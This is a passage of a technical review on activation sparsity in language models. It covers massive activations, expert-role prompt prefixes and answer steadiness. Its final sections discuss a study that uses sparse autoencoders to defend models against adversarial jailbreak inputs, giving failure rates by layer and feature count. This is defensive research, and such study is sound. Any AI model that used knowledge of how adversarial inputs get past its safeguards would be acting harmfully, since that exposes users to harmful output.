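*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces where massive activations come from. In Qwen3-8B, they appear at layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two layers. They occur mainly in the first token, almost regardless of what that token is. When placed first, 99.93% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's vocabulary and 99.77% of those in Llama 3 8B's produce them. *House of Cards* (2024) reports massive activations in Mistral-7B too, when the start-of-text marker is in first position.

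The model depends on these values, but they carry little information about the input. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that setting them to zero severely damages a model, while replacing them with their averages over many inputs does little harm. A token's high Hoyer score may therefore reflect a constant that the model adds to almost any first token.

Massive activations can also make H depend on prompt length. If the first token scores 0.92 and the other 29 score 0.21 each, the average is 0.234. Adding 15 more tokens that score 0.21 lowers it to 0.226, even if no existing token's score changes. Leaving out the first token, or reporting the median over tokens, would remove most of this effect.

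### Why the axes matter more here

The entries of a hidden state aren't a natural set of axes, unlike the units of a ReLU layer, because the weight matrices applied to it can be adjusted to cancel a rotation. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to rotate a model's hidden states without changing its output. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the non-linear functions inside each layer don't interfere because the adjusted weights undo the rotation before the non-linearity and restore it afterwards. The normalization step LayerNorm does interfere, because it subtracts the mean of the entries and so treats one direction differently from the rest. Llama models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

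*From Attention to Activation* (2024) models hidden states in the middle layers as one large value plus standard normal noise, like the example above, and considers a rotation that spreads the large value evenly. This rotation turns a value of 100 into about 1.56 in each of the 4,096 entries, and H falls from 0.57 to 0.13. A random rotation would give an H of about 0.21. The model's outputs can be identical with either rotation or with none.

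Trained models favour certain axes, since the extreme values keep appearing in the same few channels. Comparing a model with itself under different prompts keeps the axes fixed, but a difference in H between models such as Llama and Qwen could come from the axes alone.

Each unit inside the feed-forward part has its own non-linearity, so measuring sparsity along these units' axes is easier to justify. However, most current models use smooth functions such as SiLU or GELU for this non-linearity, which produce many values near zero but few exact zeros. According to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), methods developed for ReLU networks transfer poorly to such models.

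### The RIDE study

Zhang, Li and Li set out to test a common intuition: that telling a model which kind of expert it should be makes its activity sparser and its answers more certain. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen3-8B, with about 200 prompts from each of three areas (mathematics, strict output formats and commonsense questions). Each prompt appeared in five versions:

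- without a prefix, as a control
- with a correct label, such as "[RouteTag=math]"
- with a label for the wrong area
- with a placebo label containing a meaningless string
- with an expert instruction, such as "You are a Math Expert", followed by a request to solve the problem step by step

Subtracting the control's score from each other version's score, prompt by prompt, removes stable differences between prompts. The average changes in H were:

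| Model | Prefix | Early layers | Middle layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Correct label | −0.015 | −0.014 | −0.008 |
| Llama | Expert instruction | −0.016 | −0.015 | −0.012 |
| Mistral | Correct label | −0.016 | −0.012 | −0.002 |
| Mistral | Expert instruction | −0.017 | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| Qwen | Correct label | −0.005 | −0.007 | −0.001 |
| Qwen | Expert instruction | −0.003 | −0.009 | −0.007 |

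Both prefixes made activations slightly denser in every model. Zhang and colleagues don't give absolute scores, but if a vector of 4,096 entries starts with a Hoyer ratio of 0.21, a drop of 0.015 raises its effective number of active entries by about 100, or 4%.

The paper describes the changes in late layers as small or near zero but doesn't tabulate them. If the last column is an average over all layers, it suggests larger changes, because correct labels would have to raise H by about 0.02 in Mistral's late layers to offset the drop in the other two groups of layers.

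The placebo label is meant to rule out effects of length and format. Zhang and colleagues report that it left H almost unchanged, again without giving figures. The placebo is a reasonable control for the correct label, but the expert instructions are longer, so part of their effect could come from diluting the first token's score. A meaningless passage as long as the instructions would be a better control for them.

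### Steadier answers with denser activity

To measure steadiness, Zhang and colleagues randomly sampled five answers per prompt and calculated entropy and the variation between answers. Entropy describes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.33 for a 90/10 split between two tokens, and 0.69 for an even split. To calculate variation, they represented each answer's meaning as a vector and subtracted the average similarity of the ten possible pairs from 1.

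They then correlated the change in H with the change in each measure. A positive correlation means that prompts with a larger drop in H also tended to have a larger drop in entropy or variation.

| Model | Entropy, expert instruction | Entropy, correct label | Variation, expert instruction | Variation, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Mistral | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
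| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that density goes with lower entropy in Qwen but that the correlations are near zero in Llama and Mistral. This holds for the labels. For expert instructions, the correlations of 0.14 and 0.19 are weak but not zero, and variation between answers is most closely linked to H in Mistral, not Qwen. Even Qwen's correlation of 0.31 explains only about 10% of the variance in entropy change.

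The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. Zhang and colleagues mark a correlation of 0.037 as significant, which would require about 2,800 observations, but they had only about 600 prompts. They probably counted each prompt's five answers separately, although all five share the same prompt and therefore the same H. With 600 observations, a correlation must exceed about 0.08 to be significant at the 5% level. All three entropy correlations for expert instructions still exceed that threshold.

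The positive sign means that sparser activity went with less certainty, contrary to the intuition. This may be because H partly tracks how difficult or unfamiliar an input is. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured H in the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, average H rose with each of five levels of difficulty in mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was about 0.04 higher when the prompt contradicted facts the model had learned. If a helpful prefix makes a task more familiar, it could lower both H and entropy without either affecting the other.

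The two studies agree only partly. Jin and colleagues found the pattern mainly in the final layer, with weaker and less consistent trends in intermediate layers, while the RIDE effects are in early and middle layers and cover all prompt tokens. Jin and colleagues also note that the pattern is noisy for individual inputs. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) reports sparsity gaps of 0.005 to 0.049 between two groups of code-reasoning runs in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and treats sparsity only as a "descriptive correlate".

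The wording of the prefix could also link the two measures. A request to work step by step may make the opening phrases more predictable, which would lower entropy whether or not the model's confidence in its final answer increases.

### Steadiness is not robustness

Entropy and variation between answers describe how a model responds to the same prompt several times, while robustness concerns how it responds when the prompt changes. If a model answers "12" in all five attempts at a sum, and "15" in all five attempts after the question is reworded, it is steady on both versions but not robust to the rewording. A model can also be steady while giving the same wrong answer every time.

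Conversely, a model may phrase its answers in many ways, which raises entropy, but still reach the correct result every time, even when the prompt contains spelling mistakes.

Testing robustness would require perturbing each prompt, for example with typos or paraphrases, and recording how much accuracy falls. The RIDE prefixes do change the input, but Zhang and colleagues measure stability within each version, not whether a model that answers correctly on one version still does so on another. We therefore can't tell from their correlations whether sparser hidden states are more or less robust.

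### Inserting a sparse autoencoder

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested language models on adversarial inputs. At one layer, they replaced each hidden state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, built from a small number of active features, and passed the reconstruction to the later layers. They didn't retrain the models.

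An adversarial input counted as a failure when it led to harmful output. Across six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the average failure rate in the main test fell from 59.4% to 17.5%, or to 23.2% when the inputs were tailored to the modified models. In a second test, which doesn't rely on gradients and used inputs tailored to each version, the rate fell from 20.4% to 9.8%, so gradient masking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In one of the six models, however, failures in this test rose from 12.4% to 17.0%.

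Saiyed and colleagues then varied the average number of active autoencoder features at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B. The autoencoder has about 16,000 features, so the average number of active features sets a minimum for the average Hoyer score of its code, the vector of feature activations.

| Active features | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H of the code, at least | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
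| Failure rate | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |

Fewer active features went with fewer failures. In Llama-3.1-8B, the failure rate rose from 0.5% with 32 active features to 2.3% with 256, a difference of only about four prompts out of 218. Both experiments used inputs tailored to the original model, so they don't show whether greater sparsity also helps against inputs tailored to the modified one.

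The layer mattered at least as much as the number of features. The table shows selected layers, with the layer number in brackets.

| Model | No autoencoder | Earlier layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 77.3% | 0.9% (5) | 13.9% (20) | 51.4% (35) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 0.0% (7) | 0.5% (15) | 6.0% (27) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 0.0% (7) | 16.2% (15) | 53.7% (27) |

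The effect on ordinary performance is largely unknown. Saiyed and colleagues describe a trade-off between defence and usefulness, but they measure it by how often the models comply with plain harmful requests. On average, that rate fell from 30.9% to 16.0%, although it rose from 18.8% to 26.1% in Llama-3.1-8B. They don't report accuracy on ordinary tasks such as mathematics or answering questions. Without such results, a low failure rate is hard to interpret, because a model that produced only nonsense would never produce harmful instructions.

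### Sparsity or lost information

An autoencoder with fewer active features usually reconstructs the hidden state less accurately. Adversarial inputs often depend on precise details of a model's activations, so any large enough disturbance might stop them from working, whether or not it is sparse. Saiyed and colleagues cite a defence that reduced another model's failures from 94% to 0% by adding random noise to token embeddings, which doesn't impose sparsity.

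Their own results also suggest that the number of active features isn't the only factor. At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, one autoencoder left a failure rate of 22.5%. A different set of autoencoders at the same layer left between 0.5% and 2.3%, even as the number of active features varied eightfold. The autoencoders differ in training and size, and possibly in how much information they lose.

Saiyed and colleagues favour the explanation that adversarial inputs rely on a shared set of features, which the sparse bottleneck disrupts. They measured the overlap between the features that two inputs activate, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). The average overlap was 0.36 between adversarial inputs and 0.09 between adversarial and random text. But random texts overlapped with each other by 0.33, so adversarial inputs are hardly more alike than random texts.

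Saiyed and colleagues do not include a comparison at equal reconstruction error, which would be needed to separate the two explanations. One could add noise of the same size as the autoencoder's error, or compress the hidden state with a dense method such as PCA until it loses as much information. If failures fell just as much, lost information would be enough to explain the result. If the sparse autoencoder reduced failures more, at similar accuracy on ordinary tasks, that would be evidence for the sparsity explanation.

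Even then, the sparsity would be in the autoencoder's code. The reconstruction that the later layers receive is a sum of feature directions, each of which can be nonzero in every entry. The sum of 11 random directions has an H of about 0.2, even though its code has an H of at least 0.98.
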